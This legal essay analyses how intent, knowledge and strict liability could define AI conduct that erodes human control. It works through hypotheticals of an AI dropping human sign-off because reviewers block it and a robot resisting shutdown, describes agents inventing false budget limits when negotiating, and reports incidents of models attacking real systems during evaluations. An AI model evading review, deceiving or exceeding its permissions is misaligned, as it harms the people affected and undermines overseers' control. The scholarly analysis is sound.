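# Intent, knowledge and strict liability in legal definitions of AI conduct that erodes human control

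## What is a mental element, and why does AI strain it?

A mental element, which lawyers also call *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"), is the state of mind a law requires before a person is liable for an act. Most serious crimes have one. Taking a stranger's umbrella is theft if the taker knows it isn't hers and means to keep it. If she mistakenly thinks it is her own, it isn't theft, even though the owner loses the umbrella either way.

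Legislators who want to forbid AI conduct that weakens people's collective control over public decisions must decide what role, if any, state of mind should play. The usual answers come from criminal law, which developed them for people who act directly and know roughly what they are doing. An AI system has no mind that courts recognise. The company that trained it, the agency that runs it and the official who instructs it may each know a little about what it does, and perhaps none of them wants or foresees the consequences.

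### The act and the mind

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952) gives a well-known account of why crimes need a mental element. In December 1948, a fruit-stand operator and scrap collector named Morissette went deer hunting on an Air Force practice bombing range in Michigan. He found heaps of rusting bomb casings, some of which had lain there for four years or more. He loaded three tons of them onto his truck in broad daylight and later sold them for $84. Federal prosecutors charged him with knowingly stealing government property. Morissette said he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider this, ruling that Morissette had meant to take the casings and that the law required no other intent.

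The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that crime generally requires the "concurrence of an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand". He thought the idea almost as instinctive as a child's "But I didn't mean to."

### Five levels of fault

Jackson complained of the "variety, disparity and confusion" in how courts defined the guilty mind. Ten years later the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures. The Code is not itself law, but more than half the American states have borrowed heavily from it. Section 2.02 reduces the old vocabulary to four levels: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability, is a fifth possibility.

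In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a sentencing case whose opinions FindLaw reproduces, Justice Elena Kagan used two drivers to explain two of the levels of mental state. The first steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. He acts with purpose, because the injury is his "conscious object". The second is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps driving. He would prefer a clear road, but he acts with knowledge because he is practically certain that he will hit someone. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* quotes her opinion that this is enough "whatever his affirmative desire".

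Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the same case, illustrated recklessness with a man who drives through a residential neighbourhood at 80 miles an hour. The driver neither wants to hit anyone nor is certain that he will, but he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

A driver might be negligent if his brakes have squealed for months and he has never considered that they might fail. He is at fault for being unaware of the risk. Under the Code, his failure to see the danger must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take, which is a higher bar than everyday carelessness.

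Suppose a driver with new brakes, wide awake and under the speed limit, injures a pedestrian when his tyre bursts on a nail. He has done nothing wrong in any ordinary sense, but he would be liable under a rule that simply forbade injuring a pedestrian with a car. This is strict liability. Few legislatures would attach a prison term to such a rule. The Code largely confines absolute liability to violations, which are minor offences that carry fines, and to statutes outside the Code where the legislature plainly intended it. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, the version that state enacted, similarly requires one of the four levels for murder, felonies and misdemeanours, but not for violations.

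The levels are ranked, and proof of a higher one always satisfies a law that requires a lower one. Proof that a driver hit the pedestrian on purpose, for example, also satisfies a law that requires recklessness. If a criminal law names no level, the Code requires at least recklessness, so leaving the mental element out of an AI offence does not necessarily create strict liability.

### A different level for each element

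The Code also breaks offences into parts, each of which can have its own level of fault. The conduct is what the person does, and the result is what the conduct causes. A casebook on H2O defines an attendant circumstance, roughly, as a fact about the context that is true while the person acts.

In an invented offence of injuring a worker by driving into a closed lane, driving into the lane is the conduct, the closure is a circumstance and the injury is the result. A legislature might require that the driver knew he was changing lanes, was at least negligent about the closure and was reckless about hurting someone. Changing any one of these mental states produces a different crime. If the statute names a single mental state without saying which elements it applies to, the Code applies it to every material element.

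This scheme separates the conduct in Morissette's case from the circumstance. He took the casings on purpose, so the conduct was not in doubt. His defence concerned the circumstance, whether the casings still belonged to anybody, and the trial judge had treated his intention to take them as if it settled that too.

Robinson and Grall (1983), in *Element Analysis in Defining Criminal Liability*, admired the method but thought the Code carried it out badly, in a form that was sometimes unworkable and that courts sometimes ignored. Their criticism matters for drafting, because when "knowingly" comes at the start of a long sentence, a judge may not be able to tell what the defendant had to know.

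### Criminal, civil and regulatory liability

The broken leg can lead to three kinds of proceeding. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes the driver to condemn, punish and deter. He can lose his liberty and reputation if convicted, so criminal courts require a mental element and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the pedestrian sues for her medical bills and lost wages. The court has to decide who should bear the loss, so she usually does not have to show what the driver was thinking. Carelessness is often enough, and some schemes, such as workers' compensation, do not require fault. Regulatory liability aims to prevent such accidents. An agency sets standards for brakes and tyres and fines anyone who does not meet them, whether or not anyone was hurt.

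The boundaries between intent, knowledge and strict liability are less clear where lawmakers enforce regulations with criminal penalties. Jackson traced this practice to the nineteenth century. In 1814 an English court held that a person was guilty of selling impure food only if they knew it was impure. By 1846 another English court had held that a man could be penalised for possessing adulterated tobacco even though he had no reason to suspect it was adulterated. Baron Parke, one of the judges, reasoned that officers would very seldom be able to prove knowledge. Factories, traffic and the mass distribution of food and drugs then led to many more of what Jackson called public welfare offences, many of which create a danger without directly injuring anyone.

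Jackson's reasons for tolerating these offences have limits. The accused can usually prevent the violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect, the penalties are commonly small, and a conviction does not gravely damage a reputation. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on a further consideration, fair warning. Someone who handles hand grenades knows that strict rules are likely. Private gun ownership has a long lawful tradition in the United States, so merely owning a gun gives no such notice. A clerk who uses a chatbot to draft letters has presumably had even less warning than the gun owner.

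Civil liability is the least suited to AI conduct that erodes human control, because it requires a claimant who has suffered a loss. A decline in public control over government is a loss shared by everyone, and it is hard to value in money.

### Control-eroding conduct

Control-eroding conduct is conduct by or through an AI system that reduces people's collective ability to make, contest or reverse public decisions. Residents make a decision when they vote on a budget. An applicant contests one by appealing a planning refusal to someone with the power to change it. A parliament can reverse its decision to automate the benefits system only if it could still pay benefits the day after switching the system off.

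The words "collective" and "public" exclude private choices. A man who lets an AI assistant plan all his meals may have given something up, but he has as much say over his government as before. Even in personal matters, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, does not treat deference to an AI as a problem in itself or a reliable sign of disempowerment.

The definition covers two very different patterns. In one, a president who expects to lose an election has a contractor build AI agents that obey only the presidential office. The agents strike opposition voters from the roll, draft the decree that postpones the vote and direct police drones at the crowds. Rulers have long attempted such things, but they needed many people to carry them out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes that need as a check on power, because even a totalitarian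 state must staff its security forces with people, who can refuse an order. Machines could remove that check. The president's mental state is legally straightforward, because he wants the public to lose control.

The other pattern is the paper's main subject, a loss of human influence that nobody plans. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people. The second reason is less visible but may be more important. A government that needs its citizens' taxes, labour, military service and willing compliance has reason to educate and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and the paper cites them as governments that have grown more independent of the people they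 govern.

AI weakens the dependence as it takes over the work. Firms and governments adopt it because it is cheaper or faster, or because they would fall behind rivals that have adopted it. The effects also spread from one part of society to another, since a company that gains from automation can spend some of the gains on lobbying for more. In the milder version of the outcome, elections continue and politicians still formally make the decisions, but they rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain existing law. Oversight boards still meet, but they may need one AI system to check another's decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a permanent form of this condition, in which people keep formal authority but lose effective influence and any realistic means of restoring it.

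Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can happen without a plot, while every AI system faithfully does what its operators ask, simply because people and institutions follow their local incentives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a risk taxonomy, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents. Bales, whose work *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises, distinguishes "domination", in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, from "disenfranchisement", in which they play the key role in determining humanity's future. The drift can produce disenfranchisement without any domination.

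Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a forecast based on incentives and historical analogy, and they concede that they lack an outside reference point for measuring how well many of these systems serve people. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that societies notice what is happening to them, quarrel about it and resist, and finds it implausible that they would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic pressure to weaken it. A drafter can leave much of this dispute open. A law against conduct that erodes human control would be a form of resistance, and it needs only the premise that many ordinary decisions can add up to a real loss of public control, whether or not that loss ends in catastrophe.

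### Intent misses the drift, and effect catches bystanders

A hypothetical city housing office buys an AI system to rank applications for public housing and write the refusal letters. Two years later, the office employs nobody who could do the ranking by hand, and applicants who appeal get a second letter from the same system. The manager bought the system on purpose, so she intended the conduct. She knew it would make public decisions, so she knew the relevant circumstance. But she wanted shorter queues and had no attitude at all toward the result, which was a public less able to contest or reverse housing decisions.

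The paper's own examples are similar. Companies oppose AI regulation to protect future profits, and states race to develop AI for economic and strategic advantage. These actors have a purpose, but it isn't the loss of control. A law that requires purpose or knowledge regarding that loss will therefore cover the president but no one else. Recklessness and negligence cover less culpable conduct, but both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, which is hard to establish when every other housing office has bought the same product.

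The Code's basic definitions add a separate difficulty. An "act" is a bodily movement, and an "actor" is a natural person or, where relevant, a corporation or association. If the ranking system starts discarding a class of appeals without being told to, the discarding is not an act and the system is not an actor under these definitions. The law must then either attribute the discarding to somebody or use functional intent, which is intent inferred from how a system selects and pursues outcomes.

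An effect-based definition covers conduct that causes or is likely to cause the harm, whatever anyone intended. It would cover the president, and also the housing manager if her office's share of the harm is large enough to count. But suppose a charity publishes a free AI tool that helps tenants write appeals. Appeals triple, the city cannot read them all, and it hands the reading to a machine. The charity has helped to cause the loss of control, just as the manager has, and the prospect of liability might have deterred it from publishing the tool. Jackson justified dropping intent on the ground that the accused can usually prevent the harm by taking reasonable care. But if the charity had taken more care, it would have produced a better tool and probably more appeals.

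## Can an AI system itself have intent or knowledge?

Suppose a housing office's ranking system starts discarding appeals from people who have appealed before. Nobody instructed it to do this, but the vendor trained it to clear the queue, and repeat appeals take the longest. A lawyer for one of the applicants wants to know whether the system was trying to shut these people out or did so as a side effect of trying to be quick. If a clerk had thrown the letters out, the answer could determine whether the clerk acted with purpose or with some lower level of fault. Because software discarded the appeals, the lawyer must first persuade a court that the question makes sense.

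Legal scholars have given at least three answers, which differ over whether it is useful to speak of the machine's own intent, and for what purpose. None of them depends on machines being conscious or relieves the people behind the machine of responsibility.

### Three legal answers

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, say that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do. They worry that if liability depends on intention, anyone who acts through a program might escape it. They propose holding the people and companies that design, train and use the program to objective standards, which measure conduct against an external standard such as reasonable care, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with a machine.

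In one of Ayres and Balkin's examples, a chatbot invents a list of crimes when a user asks what a certain man has done. If a newspaper had printed such a list about a public figure, he would have to prove that the newspaper knew the claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to apply that test to a chatbot. They would treat the chatbot as a product that may have a defective design, and consider whether its designers took reasonable care. They would still judge a person who writes a prompt to get defamatory material by that person's state of mind.

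External standards are easier for courts to apply, but Ayres and Balkin think the best reason to consider a person's state of mind is to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood he was putting others in fear, because people who are unsure what they can legally say will censor themselves. A program has no political liberty and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit, so ignoring its state of mind seems to do no harm. But the people who pay the damages can be deterred, as the charity with the appeals tool might be, so courts still have a reason to consider those people's states of mind.

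Ayres and Balkin also make an exception to their "no" where a legal rule requires intention. They would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. English judges once applied a similar presumption to people. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, recounts that *DPP v Smith* (1961) treated a foreseeable result as intended if it was a natural consequence of the act. English law soon abandoned the rule, partly because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. In a statute on control-eroding conduct, the presumption would likewise blur the line between the president's agents and the housing office's software, because both would "intend" whatever a reasonable person could have foreseen.

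In *The Phantom Agent*, a May 2026 article, Gervais and Nay observe that courts have never had direct access to anyone's intent. Courts infer it from conduct and sometimes impute it, treating a person as having an intention whether or not he had it. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable person. Corporations have no minds, yet courts convict them by imputing an employee's state of mind to the company or by adding together what several employees knew. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that courts can use it for AI where it serves that purpose well.

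Gervais and Nay separate three layers of analysis so that attributing intent to an AI system does not make it a legal person. The status layer concerns who is a legal person with rights. The attribution layer concerns whose intent and responsibility count for a particular legal purpose. The governance layer contains the institutions that manage the risk, such as liability rules, regulation and insurance. A court can attribute intent to what a system did without affecting its legal status. Gervais and Nay argue that this is not personhood under another name, as critics might say, because attribution goes one legal doctrine at a time, so a finding in a product liability case does not carry over to a criminal trial. The system gains no right to sue or own property, and a human principal (the person or company on whose behalf it acts) remains ultimately responsible.

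They propose that courts weigh five factors:

- how far the system chose its own means, without a person directing it
- whether it kept pursuing a goal around obstacles
- whether its designers built it to invite trust or emotional attachment
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct
- where it operates, with less needed in areas such as health care or where the users are children

Of Gervais and Nay's factors, only autonomy and persistence describe anything like intention. Opacity counts because a victim who cannot reconstruct what happened cannot prove anybody's intent. That may be a good reason to shift the burden of proof to the company, but it isn't evidence of what the system was trying to do. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their factors justify treating conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and that a system might qualify in tort law but not in criminal law.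 They would not attribute a guilty mind to the machine for criminal punishment, since nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.

The comparison with corporations is limited because a court that imputes knowledge to a company usually imputes what particular people knew. In the housing case, no employee wanted or noticed the discarded appeals, so there is no such knowledge to impute. The corporate cases are good authority for holding the office responsible for what its software did, but they give little support for finding that the software itself had a purpose.

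In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents bear legal duties of their own. They call such an agent a "legal actor", meaning something to which the law attributes actions and on which it imposes duties. A legal actor can have duties without rights, much as children have rights but fewer duties than adults. To the objection that an AI system is only a tool, they respond by comparing it to a knife. We blame the person who stabs someone, not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they argue, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

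Their main concern is government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from liability afterwards. They want the law to require that AI agents used there be built to refuse illegal orders. The president's agents from the earlier example would then have a duty not to strike opposition voters from the roll, and the contractor would have a duty to build agents that comply with that duty.

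Most offences have a mental element, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to decide whether an AI agent meets it, without committing to any. A court could adopt simple rules, for example that an AI system "knows" whatever information a user puts into it, and perhaps whatever its developer fine-tuned it on or repeated often in its training data. The user's instructions and the methods the developer used to steer the system's behaviour would be evidence of intent. A court could also look at the system's written reasoning, or at the results of interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal calculations in terms people understand. Or it could let a jury weigh all of this evidence together, as one scholar has proposed for corporations.

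The rule about training data would make a system know an enormous amount. Many models were presumably trained on arguments that automating the state weakens democracy, but it would be odd to conclude that they all know the next refusal letter they write will weaken it. Knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense concerns a particular circumstance or result, and having a general theory falls well short of that.

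As a fallback, O'Keefe and colleagues propose dropping the mental element for machines. A person commits a deceptive business practice by making a false statement to obtain property while knowing it is false or being reckless about whether it is. An AI agent that never makes a false statement when trying to obtain property stays within the law, whatever its mental state, if it has one. They suggest marking the machine version of the offence with an asterisk, "deceptive business practice*", to distinguish it from the human version.

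This works for false statements because a society loses little if machines never make them. It works much less well for useful acts, such as ranking applications, drafting letters and removing a redundant approval step, which officials want done every day. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that some laws define a wrong by its purpose. Competition law often prohibits conduct intended to drive a rival out of business, though price cuts are otherwise welcome. Regulators cannot enforce such a rule against a pricing algorithm if nobody can identify intent in it. A legislature that wants to define control-eroding conduct by its purpose likewise needs a way to identify purpose in a machine.

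### A test for machine intent

Computer scientists have proposed a formal definition of intent. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have acted differently had the act not affected that outcome.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) reworks the idea by comparing the action an agent chose with an alternative it passed over. The agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that same outcome under the alternative would have made the alternative just as good in the agent's eyes. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not water them if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not have set the fire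 if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still have set it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money but did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew he would.

The same test can distinguish two systems that do the same thing. Suppose a benefits agency asks an AI system to choose between two ways of processing claims. Plan A drops human sign-off, plan B keeps it, and the system picks plan A. The numbers below represent how highly the system values each plan.

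In one version, the system values speed. It assigns a value of 10 to plan A and 7 to plan B, which is slower for reasons unrelated to sign-off. If sign-off were removed from plan B as well, the system would still prefer plan A, because sign-off doesn't affect the value of either plan.

In the other version, sign-off is an obstacle. Plan B would be worth 9 if it went through, but human reviewers reject half of such plans, and a rejected plan is worth nothing, so its expected value is 4.5. Plan A is worth 8 and no reviewer can stop it, so the system chooses plan A. If neither plan needs sign-off, plan B's expected value rises to 9 and the system switches to it.

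| Why the system picked plan A | Plan A | Plan B with sign-off | Plan B if sign-off is gone anyway | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 7 | 7 | Stays with A, so the loss of sign-off was a side effect |
| Sign-off was an obstacle | 8 | 4.5 | 9 | Switches to B, so the loss of sign-off was intended |

An observer who saw only the choice of plan A could not tell the two systems apart. The obstacle system need not value power for its own sake. It removed the reviewers because they lowered the value of something else it was pursuing. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off because it cannot deliver coffee when it is off. Under their definition, it intends to resist. Courts also treat the means a person chooses as intended. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that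 he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his reasons were public-spirited.

The speed system could still be culpable, because it may have been certain that sign-off would be lost, just as Bob was certain about the car. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, which is close to what the Code calls purpose. Ashton also defines oblique intent, the English term for a side effect that the actor foresees as virtually certain, and notes that it roughly matches the Code's "knowledge". The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an airliner to collect insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers but knows that they will die if it goes off. Under Ashton's definition, the speed system obliquely intends the loss of sign-off. A statute requiring purpose would therefore cover only the obstacle system, while one requiring knowledge would cover both.

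### Mixed motives, habits and beliefs

Real choices often have more than one reason. Suppose plan A is worth 10 because it is fast and escapes review. Plan B is slower, which reduces the value of its work to 8, and reviewers reject half of that work, which reduces it to 4. If reviewers were certain to lose their sign-off under either plan, plan B would be worth 8, still less than plan A. Under the simple test, the loss of sign-off therefore counts as a side effect. That seems wrong, because escaping review was part of plan A's appeal.

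Ward and colleagues fix this by testing outcomes in groups. If both speed and the loss of sign-off are guaranteed, plan B is worth 10, as good as plan A. Neither guarantee is enough alone, and speed by itself raises plan B only to 5. The system therefore intended both. The test excludes real side effects by requiring that no smaller group would be enough. In the pure speed case, guaranteeing speed alone makes plan B as good as plan A, so the group does not include the loss of sign-off. They add a similar condition for luck. If the reviewers were on strike that week and nobody would have signed anything, the system did not intentionally cause the loss of sign-off.

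A harder problem is that no one can inspect a deployed language model and find the value it assigns to plan B. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the definition that relies only on observing what the system chooses when circumstances change. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning roughly that it keeps choosing the best option under those changes.

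Many systems do not adapt when circumstances change. For example, a system may learn by trial and error to choose plan A because reviewers kept rejecting plan B. It may go on choosing plan A after the reviewers leave, out of something like habit, and the outcome would then count as a side effect under the behavioural test. Ashton and Franklin argue that systems of this type, which react to a situation without modelling what will follow, can still have intent. People often act intentionally out of habit, and the legal definition they borrow requires only that the agent wants an outcome, believes the act might bring it about and acts because of that belief. If they are right, the behavioural test will miss some intentions, so a negative result should not be taken as proof that a system that adapts poorly lacked intent.

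The test also depends on what the system represents about the world. Ward and colleagues use a philosopher's example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he had no idea who it was. An AI system might likewise intend to remove one approval step without representing people's collective ability to contest public decisions. If a statute required purpose about that broad, abstract result, even the obstacle system might not meet the requirement. A drafter could avoid this by attaching the mental element to something the system is likely to represent, such as the removal of a reviewer, and treating the wider loss of control as a separate element with a lower level of fault or none.

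### Measures of functional intent

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether current agents behave in the ways from which courts infer human intent. In the first, they told an agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged the task with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it rarely retried a failed command unchanged. It finished most often when it faced all four problems at once, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to start again with another approach.

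In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time, typically in less than half the permitted number of exchanges. The agents opened with extreme demands and invented budget limits, though their instructions mentioned no such tactics.

Juries do infer purpose from persistence, so Gervais and Nay have a point. But the people running the server experiment set the agent's goal. Sticking to instructions through four kinds of sabotage shows persistence, which is not quite the same as having a purpose of its own. The invented budget limits are more interesting because nobody asked for them. A natural next step would be to guarantee the buyer agent its discount in advance and see whether it still invents a limit. If it stopped, it had been lying to get the discount. Both results should be treated with some caution because Claude Code,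 an AI coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want a standard score. Under their Functional Intentionality Test, an evaluator rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or a stable objective
- foresight about consequences
- volition, or starting things without a prompt
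- temporal commitment, or persistence over time and through interruptions
- coherence between means and ends

The average of the five scores places the system at a level from 0 to 4, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. As an example, they score a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer at about 3.0, and suggest that at that level the lawyer should have to approve important clauses. They present the test as a proposal that still needs validation, so there are no findings about real systems yet, and they warn that systems might behave differently when someone is scoring them.

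Averaging the scores would be a problem in court. A system with the top score on four dimensions and zero for foresight averages 3.2, which puts it at level 3, but a person who does not foresee a consequence cannot intend it. The score also describes the system in general, while a trial concerns one act. Evidence that a defendant makes plans and sticks to them does not establish that he planned a particular burglary. The test has more promise as a guide to how much supervision a system needs, which is Chiappetta and Mahari's main aim. They stress that developers largely determine the score by deciding how much memory, planning ability and access to tools to give a system.

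*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis in computer science, focuses more on individual acts. It defines two numbers, "agency" and an "intention quotient", for systems that make decisions under uncertainty, and uses them to examine a particular harm after the fact and help decide who was responsible. The analysis generates counterfactuals, or variations on what happened, so it resembles the test that Ward and colleagues propose. A court would find this kind of evidence more useful than a general score, provided that someone could build a good enough model of the situation.

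### Stated knowledge of harm

To decide whether an AI system had knowledge, a court would need to know what the model was aware of when it acted. Knowledge may seem easier to find in a machine than purpose because a language model will answer questions about what it knows, but those answers may not show what it was aware of at the time. An incident in 2026 illustrates the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In July, its staff discovered that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The model had attacked a real software project. iTnews, in *Anthropic's Mythos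 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, reported that AISI had found no resulting real-world harm.

One possible explanation is that the model mistook the project for part of the exercise. This has happened elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic explained that the evaluators had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model in that position resembles Morissette, who took the bomb casings on purpose but thought that nobody owned them. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so such an error cannot explain its attack, though the model may still have misunderstood whose project it was.

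In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model pursued the unsanctioned attack. If investigators asked the model in a separate conversation whether attacking a stranger's project would be harmful, and it answered yes, a court might too readily conclude that the model knew this during the attack.

An agency that buys an AI system might ask it whether it would be wrong to cut human reviewers out of a decision. A good answer would show that the system can recognise the problem, but it would not establish how the system behaves. Plenty of drivers who speed would agree, if asked, that speeding is dangerous. To learn what the system does when reviewers slow it down, the agency would have to put it in that situation and watch.

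The answer also would not settle whether the model "knew" in the legal sense. The getaway driver in Justice Kagan's example knows, as he keeps his foot down, that he will hit the pedestrian. The model's answer to a separate question would show that it could recognise the harm, but not whether the harm played a part in the decision to attack. A prosecutor would have the same problem with a human defendant, and would ask the jury to infer that someone who understands a danger so readily must have noticed it at the time. That inference rests on long experience of people, and nobody has comparable experience of language models.

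### Reasoning traces as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a person's written explanation of what he was doing and why. If the benefits system wrote that plan A would stop the reviewers from interfering, a prosecutor would cite that line as evidence of intent.

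O'Keefe and colleagues caution in a footnote that it remains unclear how far these traces reflect the process that produced the answer, and they cite research on unfaithful explanations by language models. They apply this caution only to inferring innocence from a trace that contains no guilty thoughts.

The one-sidedness seems right for knowledge. A trace that mentions the loss of sign-off shows at least that the system represented it before acting, which is a large part of what knowledge requires. Its absence from the trace shows very little, since it may have shaped the choice without appearing in the text. Traces are weaker evidence both for and against purpose. A system may list the loss of sign-off among many consequences without giving it any weight, or write down a respectable reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

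Ashton was more hopeful about looking inside machines. He quoted an English trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended, and replied that you can with an algorithm. If a program calculates the probability of each result before it acts, as some planning software does, there is a record of its foresight. But engineers can read every number in a large language model and still not know how those numbers relate to a concept such as "reviewer".

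A trace is more useful as evidence to test than as proof of purpose, because investigators can check it against behaviour. Suppose the benefits system wrote that it chose plan A for speed. Investigators could rerun the choice many times with sign-off already removed under both plans. If the system keeps choosing plan A, its account holds up reasonably well, subject to the worry about habit. If it switches to plan B, the reviewers were part of the reason, whatever it wrote. A system that recognises the rerun as a test may behave differently. Investigators would also need the original version of the model, its instructions and the information it had at the time, so a statute that depended on a machine's purpose would have to require somebody to keep them.

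## Whose state of mind counts: developer, deployer or user?

A court's finding that the housing office's ranking system meant to shut people out would not by itself make anyone liable. Software owns nothing and cannot go to prison, so the court would have to connect what the system did to a person or a company. The law has several ways to do this when one party acts through another, but they all developed around human intermediaries, and most require someone in the chain to have had a guilty mind.

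### Acting through an innocent agent

In 1840 an English court tried Catherine Michael, who wanted her baby dead. She had given the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, said it was medicine and told her to give the baby a teaspoonful every night. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the five-year-old had committed any crime.

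Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the law treats a person who gets something done through somebody who cannot be guilty of it as having done it themselves. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant caused the act and had the state of mind the offence requires. The doctrine easily covers the president whose AI agents strike opposition voters from the roll. Michael's case would help the prosecutor even if the agents found their own way to do it, such as by marking the voters' addresses as invalid, because the laudanum also reached the baby by a route the mother had not planned.

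The wording of some statutes could exclude AI systems. The *Model Penal Code* refers to causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act, and a program is not a person. The equivalent federal statute applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done", which could cover an act done by a machine. A court could also treat the software as a tool, like a gun, and not use the innocent-agency doctrine at all.

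A drafter can fix the wording in a line, but the doctrine would still apply only if somebody had a guilty mind, because it works by connecting that state of mind to an act somebody else performed. The housing manager, for example, only wanted shorter queues. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says charges seemed unlikely after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, partly because no human had decided to break in.

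### Helpers, employers and companies

Aiding and abetting covers people who help with an offence. Under the Code, the helper must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating it, so the contractor who builds the president's agents is an accomplice if he wants the scheme to succeed. If he knows about the scheme but doesn't care whether it succeeds, his liability is less certain, and courts have long disagreed about suppliers in that position. Where an offence includes a result, the Code requires prosecutors to prove that the helper purposely aided the conduct, but for the result they need to prove only the level of fault that the offence itself requires. If a statute required recklessness about the loss of public control, they would need to prove only that a contractor who purposely helped to remove the reviewers was reckless about that loss.

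But there must be an offence to help with, and if the user is innocent, the machine cannot take her place as the offender. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a civil example from copyright law. A user asks an AI system, "CreatorBot", for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches smaller agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was too general to count as an act of copying, and it doesn't show that she knew about any particular infringement. The developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

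An employer's liability for employees looks more promising because it does not depend on what the employer knew. The claimant must show that an employee committed a wrong in the course of the job. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the same principle against companies when it upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates its managers had paid.

This is called vicarious liability, and it fails when software replaces the employee. If a clerk throws away appeals to punish people for complaining, his fault can be attributed to the office. If the ranking system discards the same appeals, no employee has committed a wrong, so there is no fault to attribute. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the system is not an "agent" in the legal sense either, because agency requires both sides to consent and the agent to owe the principal loyalty. The doctrine also relies on the principal's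 control, which weakens as the system chooses more of its own methods. An office that replaces ten clerks with software may therefore be liable only for its own carelessness, when it would have been liable for the wrongs of all ten. Ayres and Balkin want to prevent automation from reducing liability in this way.

A legislature could make the office liable for what its software does. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent. A slave had no legal personality, but a master who let a slave run a business was liable for its transactions, in full if he had ordered them and otherwise up to the value of the fund he had set aside. The rule worked because it passed a debt to the master. It would not satisfy a law that requires knowledge, because somebody must still have known something.

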